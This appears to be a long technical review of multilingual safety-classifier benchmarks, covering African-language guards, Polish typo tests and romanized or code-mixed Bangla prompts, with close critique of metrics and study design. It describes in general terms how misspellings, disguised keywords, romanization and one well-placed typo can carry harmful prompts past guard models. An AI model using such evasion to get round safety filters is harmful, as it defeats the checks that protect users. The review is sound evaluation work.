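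| Candidate judge | Harmful prompts blocked, English | Harmful prompts blocked, African languages |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 63% | 71% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5% | 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Claude Fable 5 also blocked 11% of the harmless prompts in African languages, against 3% in English, so an operator who counted blocks as detections would wrongly flag those prompts. Any test on altered text needs a rule, set in advance, for scoring prompts that the model blocks instead of answering. Otherwise, a misspelling that only stops the model from blocking could look like an improvement.

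### Guards trained on the benchmark's own data

Azime and colleagues also trained a small guard with 270 million parameters. They started from AfroXLMR, a model already adapted to African languages, and trained it on the benchmark's training prompts and a larger set of machine-written English prompts about 40 African countries. They describe it as competitive with models up to 30 times larger, but the larger model in the direct comparison, ShieldGemma 9B, is a weak baseline that scored 53.1% on telling safe from unsafe. Like most of the other guards, the small guard did better in English than in the African languages.

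Azime and colleagues trained Tiny Aya Earth, a small multilingual chat model, on harmless prompts paired with answers and harmful prompts paired with refusals. The training data contained no safety labels, yet the model's F1 for safe/unsafe classification in the African languages rose from 75.5% to 86.8%. Adding explicit labels to the training data gave about the same F1, 86.4%.

These gains show that a modest amount of data in the right languages can help a lot, but they would probably be smaller in practice. The test scenarios were new to the models, but Grok 3 wrote both the training and test prompts from the same instructions, and the same software translated them. A model could therefore have learned how Grok 3 words a dangerous request. Testing the trained models on prompts that people wrote from scratch would show how much of the improvement carries over.

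### Judging a reply against a written policy

In *UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026), the guard model instead reads a policy and a conversation and decides whether the assistant broke the policy.

The starting material was English questions that doctors, teachers, lawyers, religious leaders and other professionals in six African countries wrote for Google's Amplify Initiative, which had 155 contributors. For each question, GPT-5 wrote a policy of five to eight rules suited to the country and topic. Two other language models then wrote a pair of conversations, one in which the assistant follows the rules and one in which it breaks at least one of them. Google Translate produced versions in Akan, Ewe, Hausa, Igbo, Luganda, Nyanja, Swahili, Xhosa, Yoruba and Zulu.

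Abdullahi and colleagues tested 15 models in three settings: everything in English, the conversation in an African language with the policy in English, and both in the African language. These are the F1 scores, rounded to one decimal place, of the eight guards and three of the seven general models.

| Model | All English | Conversation translated | Both translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeMoGuard 8B | 36.9 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
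| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.2 | 44.5 | 37.6 |
| PolyGuard 7B | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 63.7 | 30.3 | 41.8 |
| CultureGuard 8B | 86.8 | 69.9 | 67.0 |
| DynaGuard 8B | 82.1 | 67.8 | 75.4 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |
| Qwen-3.1 32B (general) | 98.6 | 80.9 | 73.3 |
| Llama-3.3 70B (general) | 98.5 | 87.6 | 76.5 |
| DeepSeek-3.1 671B (general) | 98.4 | 83.1 | 80.6 |

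The best general model in English, Qwen-3.1 32B, scores 98.56, and the best guard model, the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard, scores 97.26. When both the policy and the conversation are in an African language, their scores fall by 25 and 19 points respectively, even though the text is unaltered.

The remaining scores are weaker than they look. NeMoGuard's score of 1.41 suggests that F1 is calculated here for violations only, as in the last column of the table of invented classifiers. If so, and if about half of the conversations break the policy, as the way they were created implies, a model that labeled every conversation a violation would score 67. Five of the eight guards score below that when everything is in an African language, and CultureGuard only matches it.

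PolyGuard's slight improvement outside English is doubtful. Abdullahi and colleagues found that it missed more violations in English than in the African languages. This could happen if the guard simply flags more text in languages it handles poorly, which would raise its F1 for violations.

Several of the guards also did poorly at the task in English. Llama Guard and NeMoGuard work from fixed lists of harms and were not built to apply a supplied policy, so their low scores are weak evidence of difficulty with African languages. DynaGuard and the two gpt-oss-safeguard models are designed to read a policy, so their scores are a fairer measure. None of the 15 models had trained on policies and conversations in African languages, and the eight guards did not include one built for very wide language coverage, such as *CREST* (2025), which trains on 13 languages to cover 100.

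Translating both the policy and the conversation usually lowered scores more than translating the conversation alone, but DynaGuard's score rose by almost eight points. The score of the 120-billion-parameter gpt-oss-safeguard fell by nearly 30. Abdullahi and colleagues suggest that heavy safety training on English made the larger model less flexible. This explanation is less convincing because the smaller version had the same kind of training and was the best guard in the test.

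### How much of the loss comes from translation

A mistranslated rule can turn a violation into compliance, and the benchmark would then mark a correct answer as an error. Abdullahi and colleagues had a language model score the translations, and dropped every pair in which the policy or the conversation scored 70% or less. They chose that cut-off by having four native speakers review 20 examples each, in Swahili, Hausa, Yoruba and Igbo. They used the same cut-off for the other languages without having native speakers check it.

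The filter cut the Igbo test set from 388 items to 98 and the Nyanja set from 144 to 39, but removed none from Akan or Swahili. The policies left in Igbo may be the simpler ones, which would make the models look better there, while any remaining mistranslations would make them look worse. Across the models that Abdullahi and colleagues charted, the error rate with everything translated was 44% in Nyanja and 24% in Swahili, but the Nyanja figure rests on only 39 items and has a margin of error of up to about 16 points either way.

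Even a perfect translation may not resemble what people type. Standard Yoruba, for instance, uses tone marks and dots under some letters, but many people omit them when typing on a phone. The clean score therefore measures performance on a form of Yoruba that a guard may seldom receive.

*SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence on whether using translated prompts distorts the performance gap with English. It covers seven Southeast Asian languages: Burmese, Indonesian, Malay, Tagalog, Tamil, Thai and Vietnamese. In one part, fluent speakers corrected machine translations of English prompts. In another, native speakers wrote prompts about local topics in both English and their own language. Performance was on average 5.7 points lower than in English on the translated prompts and 6.1 points lower on the others. In these languages, at least, translation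 did not create the gap or hide much of it. The annotators were paid and wrote carefully, so neither part captures casual spelling.

Cultural knowledge mattered far more, because a guard that doesn't know about a taboo will miss it however the text is spelled. Scores on a third set of prompts, which requested content about things one should not do in a particular country, were about 36 points lower than on the general prompts in the first part, in both English and the local languages.

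### Why the Southeast Asian gap looks so small

A drop of about six points is small compared with the African results, presumably partly because languages such as Indonesian and Vietnamese have much more training data than Wolof or Ewe. Tamil and Burmese had the lowest scores of the seven languages.

Benchmark results also depend on the measure used. Tasawong and colleagues used the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes precision and recall over every possible threshold. A guard that ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones can do well on this measure even when all its scores are below 0.5, the usual threshold for flagging a prompt. ShieldGemma 9B scored 86.0 in English and 83.2 in the Southeast Asian languages. When they varied the threshold for ShieldGemma 9B and Llama Guard 3, F1 was highest at a threshold of around 0.1.

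Some of the poor results on African languages may therefore come from a badly placed threshold, which is easier to fix than a model's weak grasp of the language. Llama Guard's tendency to miss harm is consistent with this. Publishing the raw scores for the African-language prompts would settle the question. Moving the threshold would not help every guard, since the smallest PolyGuard model fell from 91.3 to 75.8 even on this lenient measure.

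### An early warning about baselines

Yang, Dan and colleagues had already found lower scores in languages with less data in October 2024, when they tested older guards on machine-translated prompts in *Benchmarking LLM Guardrails in Handling Multilingual Toxicity*. On one set, the guard Aegis-Defensive fell from an F1 of 63.8 in English to 23.1 in Bengali and Swahili, and it raised many false alarms in those two languages. On a set of only unsafe prompts, where false alarms are impossible, it scored higher in other languages than in English.

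Yang and colleagues also tested harmful prompts that mix several languages, and reported that the mixing caused a significant drop in performance. The drop is clear only in comparison with English.

| Guard | English | One other language | Mixed languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis-Defensive | 94.5 | 83.8 | 86.3 |
| MD-Judge | 92.3 | 37.1 | 49.6 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 75.3 | 62.7 | 62.8 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 80.2 | 76.7 | 75.3 |

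Two of the guards did better on mixed-language prompts than on prompts in a single non-English language, and the other two hardly changed. Most of the loss that seems to come from mixing languages was already present on the single-language prompts. MD-Judge gained 12 points on mixed prompts, perhaps because they contain some words from languages it handles well.

### How few studies alter the text

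Neither African benchmark includes altered versions of its prompts, so their scores do not measure robustness. This omission is common. *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English* (Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 43 studies from 2021 to mid-2025 and found that only 30% of the datasets explicitly included adversarial examples. Many papers did not report whether their datasets included any, so the true share could be higher.

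The share that tests perturbations in the sense used here is probably lower, because the review uses "adversarial" for any trick for getting a harmful answer out of a chat model, such as asking it to play a role. Of the 42 studies with experiments, most looked only at chat models' answers, three classified only prompts, and two classified both. If adversarial examples were equally common in every kind of study, one or two of the 42 would combine them with prompt classification.

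Counting only datasets that cover low-resource languages leaves even fewer. On Joshi and colleagues' scale of language resources, which runs from 0 (lowest) to 5 (highest), about 90% of the datasets included a class 5 language, 20.5% included one from class 1, and 7.7% included one from class 0. The search terms centred on large language models, so the review largely omits older research on hate-speech classifiers, which has a longer history of testing with misspellings.

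Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in a later review of 50 studies, *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*. They found that researchers have reported weaknesses to mixed-language prompts but seldom evaluated them. They note that people in much of Africa ordinarily switch languages mid-conversation, so a benchmark that leaves this out misses everyday speech as well as attacks.

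## Tests with misspellings and random character noise

The simplest way to test a classifier on altered text is to choose the alterations beforehand, apply them to labelled items and count the errors. The alterations don't depend on the classifier, so researchers can reuse the same altered items to test others. These tests measure something close to average-case error, but not worst-case error.

### English tests

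In the 2018 paper *All You Need is "Love"*, Gröndahl and colleagues rebuilt seven hate-speech classifiers and tested them on posts with typos, changed word boundaries and added harmless words. All seven were brittle. Character-based classifiers withstood the changes better than word-based ones, probably because word-based classifiers treat a misspelled word as unknown. Training on altered posts helped but did not remove the weakness. Researchers have since tried the same approach on obfuscated Korean.

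*HateCheck* (Röttger et al., 2020) made misspelling a standard test for hate-speech classifiers. It sorts short English statements into 29 tests, each isolating one thing a classifier should handle, such as negation, a threat or a quotation that condemns hate. Five of the tests cover spelling: swapped letters, missing letters, missing spaces, added spaces, and digits in place of letters, as in "w3ather". The two BERT models in the study scored between 38% and 48% on the last two spelling tests.

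Every item in the spelling tests is hateful, so accuracy is the share of hateful items that the classifier catches, and those scores mean miss rates of 52% to 62%. The tests don't measure how often a classifier wrongly flags harmless posts, so one that flagged every misspelled post, including "the w3ather is lovely", would score 100%.

Newer guard models have the same weakness as these older BERT models. In *On Guardrail Models' Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks* (2025), Bassani and Sanchez compared 15 guard models and found that simple changes to a text, such as typos and disguised keywords, could get it past most of them. A guard model that fails on misspelled Tamil may therefore have trouble with misspellings in general rather than with Tamil in particular.

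### Which languages got spelling tests

Multilingual HateCheck extended the suite in 2022 to ten languages, including Arabic, Hindi, Mandarin and Polish. The spelling tests had to change with the writing system. In Mandarin, for example, they replace a character with another that sounds the same, split a character into its parts, or write it in pinyin, the standard Latin spelling. Replacing one Chinese character changes a whole syllable and often a whole word, a much bigger change than swapping two letters in a Polish word. A classifier could therefore score lower in Mandarin than in Polish because the alteration is larger.

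None of the ten is a low-resource language in the usual sense. In *SGHateCheck*, Ng, Prakash and colleagues (2024) applied the method in Singapore, with tests in Mandarin, Malay, Tamil and Singlish, the country's colloquial English. They kept the spelling tests for Singlish and Mandarin but omitted them for Malay and Tamil to simplify translation.

A translator can't translate a typo, so someone has to invent a comparable error in the new language and check how it changes the word. For example, the Tamil word மரம் (*maram*, "tree") has a dot over its last letter that cancels the letter's vowel. Omitting the dot adds a sound, making the word *marama*.

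Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues (2026), in *SEAHateCheck*, added Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese. They give conflicting accounts of the spelling tests, writing in one passage that they left out spelling variations to streamline translation and in another that Indonesian, Tagalog and Vietnamese include them. The tables of item counts resolve the conflict, since they list altered items only for Singlish and Mandarin, and none for the four new languages, Malay or Tamil.

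The two suites include spelling tests for only two languages, a variety of English and one of the best-resourced languages in the world.

### Scores on altered Singlish and Mandarin

Ng and colleagues trained five language models on hate-speech data in English, Mandarin and Malay and tested them on SGHateCheck. The table shows the percentage of hateful items each model detected. The "altered" columns are unweighted averages over the five Singlish spelling tests and the three Mandarin ones.

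| Model | Singlish, all | Singlish, altered | Mandarin, all | Mandarin, altered | Malay | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 80 | 75 | 93 | 73 | 55 | 20 |
| SeaLLM 7B | 75 | 73 | 87 | 69 | 91 | under 1 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 50 | 45 | 79 | 59 | 58 | 0 |
| mBERT | 21 | 14 | 42 | 32 | 40 | 9 |
| SEA-LION 7B | 2 | 2 | 17 | 12 | 8 | 0 |

The three strongest models detected hateful Mandarin at rates 17 to 21 points lower when the text was altered than they did overall. In Singlish, the difference was 2 to 6 points. The "all" columns include the altered items, so the gaps between altered and unaltered text are slightly wider.

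However, the comparison is unpaired, because the spelling tests use a small selection of sentences that may be easier or harder to recognize than the rest. Three of the five models caught a larger share of the Singlish items with missing spaces than of hateful Singlish items in general (37% versus 21% for mBERT). Removing spaces is unlikely to make hate speech easier to spot, so those sentences were probably easier to begin with.

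The samples also contain few distinct sentences. Each spelling test starts from 6 to 20 template sentences, and a program fills a blank in each with the names of different groups. A hundred items may be only ten sentences, each repeated with ten group names, so one unusual sentence can change a score a lot.

Missing letters were the hardest of the Singlish tests for Mistral, SeaLLM and LLaMA2. Mistral caught 81% of items with swapped letters but 63% of those with missing ones. This may be because a swap keeps all of a word's letters, while a deletion removes one. mBERT did worst on added spaces, catching only 2% of those items.

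Spelling tests in Tamil would have been nearly useless with these models. Their training data contained no Tamil hate speech, and they missed at least 80% of the hateful items even without misspellings, so their detection rates could have fallen by at most 20 percentage points. In Malay, SeaLLM caught about nine in ten hateful items, so a spelling test could have measured a fall of almost any size.

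By the time of SEAHateCheck, better models scored high enough in Tamil as well for a drop to be measurable. OpenAI's o3-mini, a small reasoning model from January 2025, reached an F1 of 86.0 in Tamil, 82.6 in Tagalog and 80.2 in Thai without any extra training. But the suite has no altered items in these languages, so it can't be used to measure how much altered text lowers those scores.

Ng and colleagues found that character-level changes to the Singlish and Mandarin items lowered the scores of several models, and that extra training on hate-speech data helped inconsistently. They describe the newer models' results on these altered items mainly in words, and their accuracy tables for the hand-checked items leave out the spelling tests.

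They also suggest that some models may have got worse at Mandarin because that extra training included too few altered spellings. Gemma's F1, for instance, fell from 77.0 to 65.0. But its F1 rose from 74.5 to 86.2 in Singlish, which also has spelling tests. Gemma's errors on unaltered Mandarin items are a better explanation. After the extra training, its accuracy on statements that quote hate in order to condemn it fell from 44% to 7%.

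### Random typos in Polish

The best controlled test outside English is in Polish, which *PL-Guard* (Krasnodębska, Seweryn and colleagues, 2025) calls a medium-resource language. The paper's test set has 900 items, most of them answers written by chat models. Annotators labelled 200 as safe and 50 in each of 14 categories of harm. A program then made an altered copy of every item, which allows a paired comparison.

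For each input sentence, the program chose a number of edits between 1 and 20, with every number equally likely, then chose the type and position of each edit at random. The edits included dropped diacritics, neighboring-key typos, errors typical of scanned text, and letters deleted, inserted, swapped or replaced. In one safe item, "językowy" ("linguistic") became "jzeykowy" and "systemów" ("of systems") became "systemow".

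The scores below are macro-F1 for classifying text as safe or unsafe. The models were tested as released, and the GPT models received only the names of the harm categories.

| Model | Clean | Altered | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 0.924 | 0.882 | −0.042 |
| PolyGuard-Ministral | 0.871 | 0.814 | −0.057 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen-Smol | 0.745 | 0.665 | −0.080 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.840 | 0.753 | −0.087 |
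| WildGuard | 0.766 | 0.675 | −0.091 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.826 | 0.792 | −0.034 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.810 | 0.741 | −0.069 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.812 | 0.559 | −0.253 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.690 | 0.703 | +0.013 |

The three PolyGuard models, whose training data includes Polish, lost somewhat less performance than Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, whose developers did not target Polish. But the differences are small, and the weakest PolyGuard model lost nearly as much as Llama Guard 3.

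The strangest result is that GPT-4.1's performance dropped three to four times as much as that of the smaller GPT-4.1-mini. Other prompts did not help, and the drop grew to 0.321 when the prompt included definitions of the harm categories. Krasnodębska and colleagues do not explain why.

Macro-F1 doesn't show whether a model missed more unsafe items or wrongly flagged more safe ones. A model would score 0.56 if it missed about 390 of the 700 unsafe items and flagged no safe ones, or if it caught every unsafe item but flagged about 174 of the 200 safe ones.

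GPT-4.1's score for naming the category of harm fell from 0.774 to 0.530, which suggests that its errors were mostly missed harm. The score would have fallen less if the model had still recognized the harmful items and only flagged too many safe ones. However, replies in an unexpected format could have caused the same drop if the scoring program counted them as safe.

With one example per category in its prompt, GPT-4.1-nano scored 0.437 on clean text, the same as a program that calls everything unsafe, and 0.460 on altered text. This small rise is not a sign of robustness, because a model that flags everything would gain that much by correctly passing four or five safe items. Noise can raise a bad classifier's score by occasionally changing a wrong answer to a right one.

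### Why a small Polish model held up

Krasnodębska and colleagues also trained three models. One was HerBERT, a small Polish version of BERT. The others were Llama Guard 3 and a version of Llama that the Polish PLLuM project had adapted to the language, each with 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on three datasets of increasing size. The smallest has 6,487 items from the same collection as the test. The middle one adds 8,029 machine-translated items from WildGuard's data, and the largest adds 135,497 Polish items from PolyGuard's.

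| Model | Smallest set | Middle set | Largest set |
|---|---|---|---|
| HerBERT | 0.927 → 0.913 | 0.931 → 0.901 | 0.935 → 0.879 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.889 → 0.782 | 0.886 → 0.789 | 0.938 → 0.814 |
| Llama-PLLuM 8B | 0.815 → 0.721 | 0.891 → 0.794 | 0.929 → 0.748 |

HerBERT lost only 0.014 with the smallest training set. If its errors split evenly between misses and false alarms, its mistakes rose from about 45 to about 54 in 900 items. The test used only one altered copy of each item, so another random draw of typos could shrink or double that difference. The contrast with the larger models is too big to dismiss as chance.

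The last column is the most useful comparison in the study because all three models had the same training data and almost the same clean score, between 0.929 and 0.938, yet their scores fell by 0.056, 0.124 and 0.181. The data and starting scores can't explain that spread, so something about the models themselves or how they were set up must matter.

HerBERT's small size alone is unlikely to explain its smaller loss, since PolyGuard-Qwen-Smol is also small and lost 0.080. Familiarity with Polish doesn't explain it either, because the PLLuM model had extra Polish training and lost the most. A tokenizer built for Polish might help HerBERT, but Altıntaş and colleagues found that tokenizers that keep words whole tend to be more vulnerable to noise.

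The models also differ in how they read the text and choose a label. HerBERT reads only the text and picks a label directly. The two Llama models read the text inside a long template that describes the categories of harm, then generate the label as a chat model would. This may make their judgments easier to disrupt. Nobody has tested that here, though it would be simple to train a Llama model to pick a label directly and repeat the comparison.

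HerBERT's resilience may also come partly from the test set. Its training and test items were produced by the same process, and the same few chat models wrote the answers in both. A classifier can learn the phrases those models use when they comply with a harmful request. These phrases appear throughout an answer, so a few typos would leave most of them intact.

Results on other data give this idea some support. On an unaltered Polish translation of WildGuard's test set, the HerBERT model with the smallest training set scored only 0.678, while Llama Guard 3 scored 0.794 after the same training. With the largest training set, HerBERT's score on that test rose to 0.828, but its loss from typos quadrupled, from 0.014 to 0.056. An operator who chose the HerBERT version with the smallest drop would therefore get the one that scores worst on unfamiliar text.

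More training data had mixed effects on the other models. Llama Guard 3 did better on altered text with each larger set, while the PLLuM model improved and then got worse. For all three models, the drop in performance from clean to altered text was greatest after training on the largest set. The extra items were mostly clean translations, so they may have made the models rely more on correctly spelled words. But the smallest set also consists largely of clean answers from chat models, and the sets differ in size, topics and labelling. Adding typos to half of the largest set would test this explanation more fairly.

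The HerBERT version with the smallest training set was the most robust model in the study, though Krasnodębska and colleagues draw this conclusion about HerBERT in general. The version with the largest training set did no better than PolyGuard-Qwen, which had no training on their collection and scored 0.882 on altered text, with a drop of 0.042.

### The missing English half

Krasnodębska and colleagues translated the test set into English but did not make an altered English copy, so their results cannot show whether typos lower scores more in Polish than in English. That comparison requires scores on both the original and altered text in each language. A figure from Bassani and Sanchez cannot replace the missing English score, because they used different test items and alterations.

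Even the clean English scores are hard to interpret. Llama Guard 3 scored 0.786 in English and 0.840 in Polish, and GPT-4o-mini scored 0.787 and 0.826. These models are unlikely to understand Polish better than English. The English text came from translation software and nobody checked it by hand, so some items may have lost the detail that made them harmful. Llama Guard 3 also has an advantage in Polish because annotators started from its labels and corrected them, and reviewers tend to leave a suggested label unchanged when they are in doubt.

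A fair comparison with English would need careful translations and the same program for making typos in both languages. Dropped diacritics would still be a problem, since English has almost none. The cleanest solution is to report each kind of edit separately and compare only the kinds that apply to both languages.

### What random edits miss

Random edits mostly land on words that don't matter. If a classifier's decision on a 40-word answer depends on one word, and ten edits each fall on a word chosen at random, the chance that at least one hits the decisive word is

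1 − (1 − 1/40)¹⁰ = 0.22.

Someone who changed only that word would leave the other 39 intact, so the message would also be easier to read than the randomly damaged one. HerBERT scored 0.913, but one well-placed typo might still defeat it.

The Polish test also tries only one altered version of each item. Researchers could easily measure the effect of repeated tries by making 20 randomly altered copies of each item and counting how many unsafe items a classifier misses at least once.

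The Polish test, however, probably overstates how much ordinary typing mistakes affect the classifiers. Its altered items average ten or eleven edits, and few people make that many mistakes in a sentence, apart from leaving off accents. Some of the items are hard to read even for someone who knows the original. Krasnodębska and colleagues do not report asking Polish speakers whether they could still understand the most heavily altered ones. Grouping scores by the number of edits would help with both problems, because items with one to three edits come closest to what people type, and the rest would show how quickly each model's scores fall as edits increase.

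## The same request in native script, Latin letters and mixed languages

The Polish test compares each item with a misspelled copy. Other researchers have used the same design to test everyday changes, such as typing Bangla in Latin letters or putting English words into a Tamil sentence. These paired tests give the most direct evidence of how much the written form alone affects a safety classifier.

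BanglaShield is the most detailed study. Kabir and colleagues collected 10,245 Bangla prompts from six datasets and set aside 2,049 for testing. Every prompt has a version in Bangla script, one in Latin letters and one that mixes languages. A translation model made the romanized versions, with instructions to change only the script. For the mixed versions, a program translated each prompt into English, Hindi or Urdu, matched the translated words to the Bangla words, and replaced about 40% of the Bangla words with their matches.

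### What pairing adds

Romanized prompts collected from the internet might be shorter, ruder or about different topics than prompts in Bangla script, and any of these differences could change a classifier's error rate. Pairing each romanized prompt with the same request in Bangla script rules out these differences.

Pairing also makes small differences easier to measure. Gemma 4, a Google model, gave the correct severity label to 51.2% of the prompts in Bangla script and 50.6% in Latin letters. If those figures came from two separate samples of 2,049 prompts each, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.6 points. With the same prompts in both scripts, it is about 0.5 points, because most prompts get the same result in both. Separate samples would have to be about nine times as large to be as precise.

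McNemar's test uses only the prompts whose result changes. Let b be the number that a model gets right in Bangla script and wrong in the altered form, and c the number that go the other way. The test statistic is

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c).

If the written form made no difference, about as many prompts would change from right to wrong as from wrong to right, and χ² would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time. When the prompts were romanized, Gemma 4 went from right to wrong on about 64 and from wrong to right on about 49. This gives a χ² of about 1.7, so the change could easily be due to chance. For Cohere's Command A+, the counts are about 260 and 14, and χ² is about 219, well above 3.84.

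Macro-F1 needs another method because it isn't a simple average over prompts. Kabir and colleagues used a paired bootstrap. They drew 2,049 prompts at random from the test set, allowing repeats and keeping the versions of each prompt together, and recalculated the change in macro-F1. They did this 1,000 times and took the middle 95% of the results as the interval. Under romanization, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 9.5 points (interval 7.3 to 11.7) and Gemma 4 lost 1.3 (interval from a loss of 2.8 to a gain of 0.3).

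These intervals are probably slightly too narrow, because some prompts are variants of one another and the random draws treat them as unrelated. The bigger problem is that neither method can detect a bad conversion. If the program garbles a prompt while changing its script, the two versions differ in more than form, and a larger sample won't fix that.

### Miss rates in the three forms

The table shows the percentage of unsafe prompts that each system labelled safe. TigerLLM is a chat model built for Bangla, and IndicGuard is a guard model for ten Indian languages.

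| System | Bangla script | Code-mixed | Romanized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 47.4 | 47.3 | 49.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 50.2 | 46.8 | 60.7 |
| Command A+ | 49.2 | 57.9 | 87.8 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 51.8 | 55.5 | 61.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.8 | 37.7 | 54.4 |
| TigerLLM 9B | 47.6 | 49.6 | 67.4 |
| **Mean of the six chat models** | 47.0 | 49.1 | 63.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 57.3 | 60.1 | 51.8 |
| PolyGuard | 32.7 | 35.2 | 60.4 |
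| IndicGuard | 30.3 | 32.3 | 62.9 |

Romanization raises the chat models' mean miss rate by 16 points, while code-mixing raises it by only 2. Without Command A+, which labeled 92% of all romanized prompts safe, the increase from romanization is 12 points. TigerLLM's miss rate rose by 20 points despite its extra Bangla training.

PolyGuard and IndicGuard miss far fewer unsafe prompts than most of the chat models when the prompts are in Bangla script, but about as many when they are in Latin letters. An operator would not expect this from the usual published scores. *IndicGuard* (2026), for example, reports an F1 of 0.85 for Bengali prompts, close to the 0.86 for English, with a separate model trained for each language.

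Llama Guard 3 seems to improve under romanization, but only because it flags more of everything.

| Guard | Misses, script | Misses, romanized | False alarms, script | False alarms, romanized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 57.3% | 51.8% | 1.0% | 19.8% |
| PolyGuard | 32.7% | 60.4% | 2.3% | 5.6% |
| IndicGuard | 30.3% | 62.9% | 10.6% | 4.7% |

When prompts were written in Latin letters, Llama Guard 3 caught about 74 more unsafe ones but wrongly flagged about 131 more safe ones, so its overall accuracy fell from 61.9% to 59.1%. IndicGuard flagged fewer prompts of both kinds, so part of its higher miss rate comes from flagging prompts less readily overall.

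The normal-curve model used earlier to illustrate thresholds can roughly separate the two effects. In that model, the distance between the average safe and unsafe scores shrinks from 2.1 to 0.8 standard deviations for Llama Guard 3, from 2.4 to 1.3 for PolyGuard, and from 1.8 to 1.3 for IndicGuard. By this estimate, Llama Guard 3 lost the most ability to tell safe prompts from unsafe ones, even though its miss rate improved. Moving the threshold could restore some of IndicGuard's detections but would do little for Llama Guard 3.

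### Some misses may be correct answers

With a few exceptions, Kabir and colleagues gave every prompt in a category of a source dataset the same label instead of labeling each prompt individually. XSafety, a multilingual benchmark, supplied 520 of the 1,351 unsafe test prompts. They labeled none of its prompts safe, and all of its mental-health prompts count as harmful.

*BanglaVeilGuard* (Hassan and Hossain, 2026) also draws on XSafety but treats mental-health prompts as ones that a chat model should answer, such as a question about how to talk calmly with a friend who is always negative. A classifier that labels this question safe is right, but BanglaShield's labels would probably count that verdict as a miss.

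Labels like these probably inflate the miss rates in all three forms. They are less likely to explain the rise under romanization, because each prompt keeps its label. Only 80 of the 499 prompts labelled Severe come from XSafety, so this group can be used as a check. On these prompts, PolyGuard's miss rate rises from 16% in Bangla script to 45% in Latin letters, and IndicGuard's rises from 16% to 52%. Llama Guard 3 misses about 37% in both scripts. The increases for the two newer guards are therefore more reliable than the absolute miss rates for all unsafe prompts.

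### Why Latin letters cost more

Kabir and colleagues also trained their own classifier, starting from MuRIL, a 237-million-parameter Google language model for Indian languages. They trained separate versions on one form of the prompts or on all three. These are the macro-F1 scores for the four severity levels.

| Test prompts | Trained on script | Trained on code-mixed | Trained on romanized | Trained on all three |
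|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangla script | 87.2 | 81.2 | 44.7 | 87.8 |
| Code-mixed | 76.3 | 85.9 | 34.6 | 88.3 |
| Romanized | 39.4 | 42.9 | 80.2 | 84.4 |

The version trained only on Bangla script scores 87.2 on Bangla script and 48 points lower on romanized prompts. The version trained only on romanized prompts scores 80.2 on them, so romanized text keeps most of the information a classifier needs to choose the right label. The 7-point difference between 87.2 and 80.2 is a rough estimate of how much romanization lowers the score of a classifier trained on it. The rest of the 48-point drop comes from unfamiliarity with romanized text. MuRIL's original training included transliterated text, but this evidently wasn't enough to prevent the drop.

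The version trained on all three forms scores even higher on romanized prompts, at 84.4. But it also trained on three times as many examples, so the gain over 80.2 may come partly from longer training. With only one training run for each version, a difference as small as 87.2 versus 87.8 could be chance, but the gap between 39.4 and 80.2 is far too large for that.

Jawad, Jim and colleagues (2026), in *5-Dialects-BN*, attribute models' trouble with romanized Bangla more to lost information than to unfamiliar letters. Latin spelling merges some Bangla sounds that the native script distinguishes, such as long and short vowels. They tested seven chat models on about 600 sentences in standard Bangla and five regional dialects, and as a check converted romanized text back to Bangla script by fixed rules. On a measure of how closely the output matches a human translation, Gemini 3 Flash's translations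 into English scored 62.1 from the original script, 57.8 from Latin letters and 55.6 from the converted text. If unfamiliar letters were the whole problem, the conversion should have raised the score.

The check is weaker than it looks because the converted text had character error rates of 14% to 21%, so the models were reading badly misspelled Bangla. Jawad and colleagues also tried ISO 15919, a scholarly system that uses accents to distinguish the sounds. Gemini lost 4.2 points with it and 4.6 with their usual spelling. If merged sounds were the main cause, Gemini should have lost much less with ISO 15919. Unfamiliarity fits both this result and the training table better.

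Heavier token splitting does not explain the average loss either. Jawad and colleagues found that romanized Bangla usually takes fewer tokens per character than Bangla script, although sentences split into unusually many tokens did show larger losses.

The loss also depends on the task. Without examples in the prompt, romanization lowered GPT-4o-mini's translation score by about a third, but it lowered the seven models' average F1 by only 1.6 points when they classified sentences as subjective or objective. A model can fail to understand much of a sentence and still classify it correctly if the words it does understand are enough, so translation results are a poor guide to how far a safety classifier's scores will fall.

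Code-mixing may have reduced performance so little in BanglaShield because the program kept about 60% of the words in Bangla script and in their original order, and wrote Hindi and Urdu words in their own scripts. Many people would instead type the entire sentence in Latin letters. Neither the language of the inserted words nor their number made much difference, though the program varied the number only within a narrow range.

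Some mixed sentences are also nonsense. In one complaint, where a customer asks how to get help from a seller, the program replaced the Bangla word for "help" with the English word "for". Nobody checked the altered prompts by hand. Such errors could make mixed prompts harder to classify than real ones, but the neat division between scripts could make them easier.

### A classifier with almost no misses

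The classifier trained on all three forms misses 0.7% of unsafe prompts in Bangla script, 1.0% in mixed text and 0.4% in Latin letters. It also gives 81.7% of prompts the correct severity level in all three forms, compared with 34.5% to 45.9% for the chat models. Its performance on safe prompts makes these results much less impressive.

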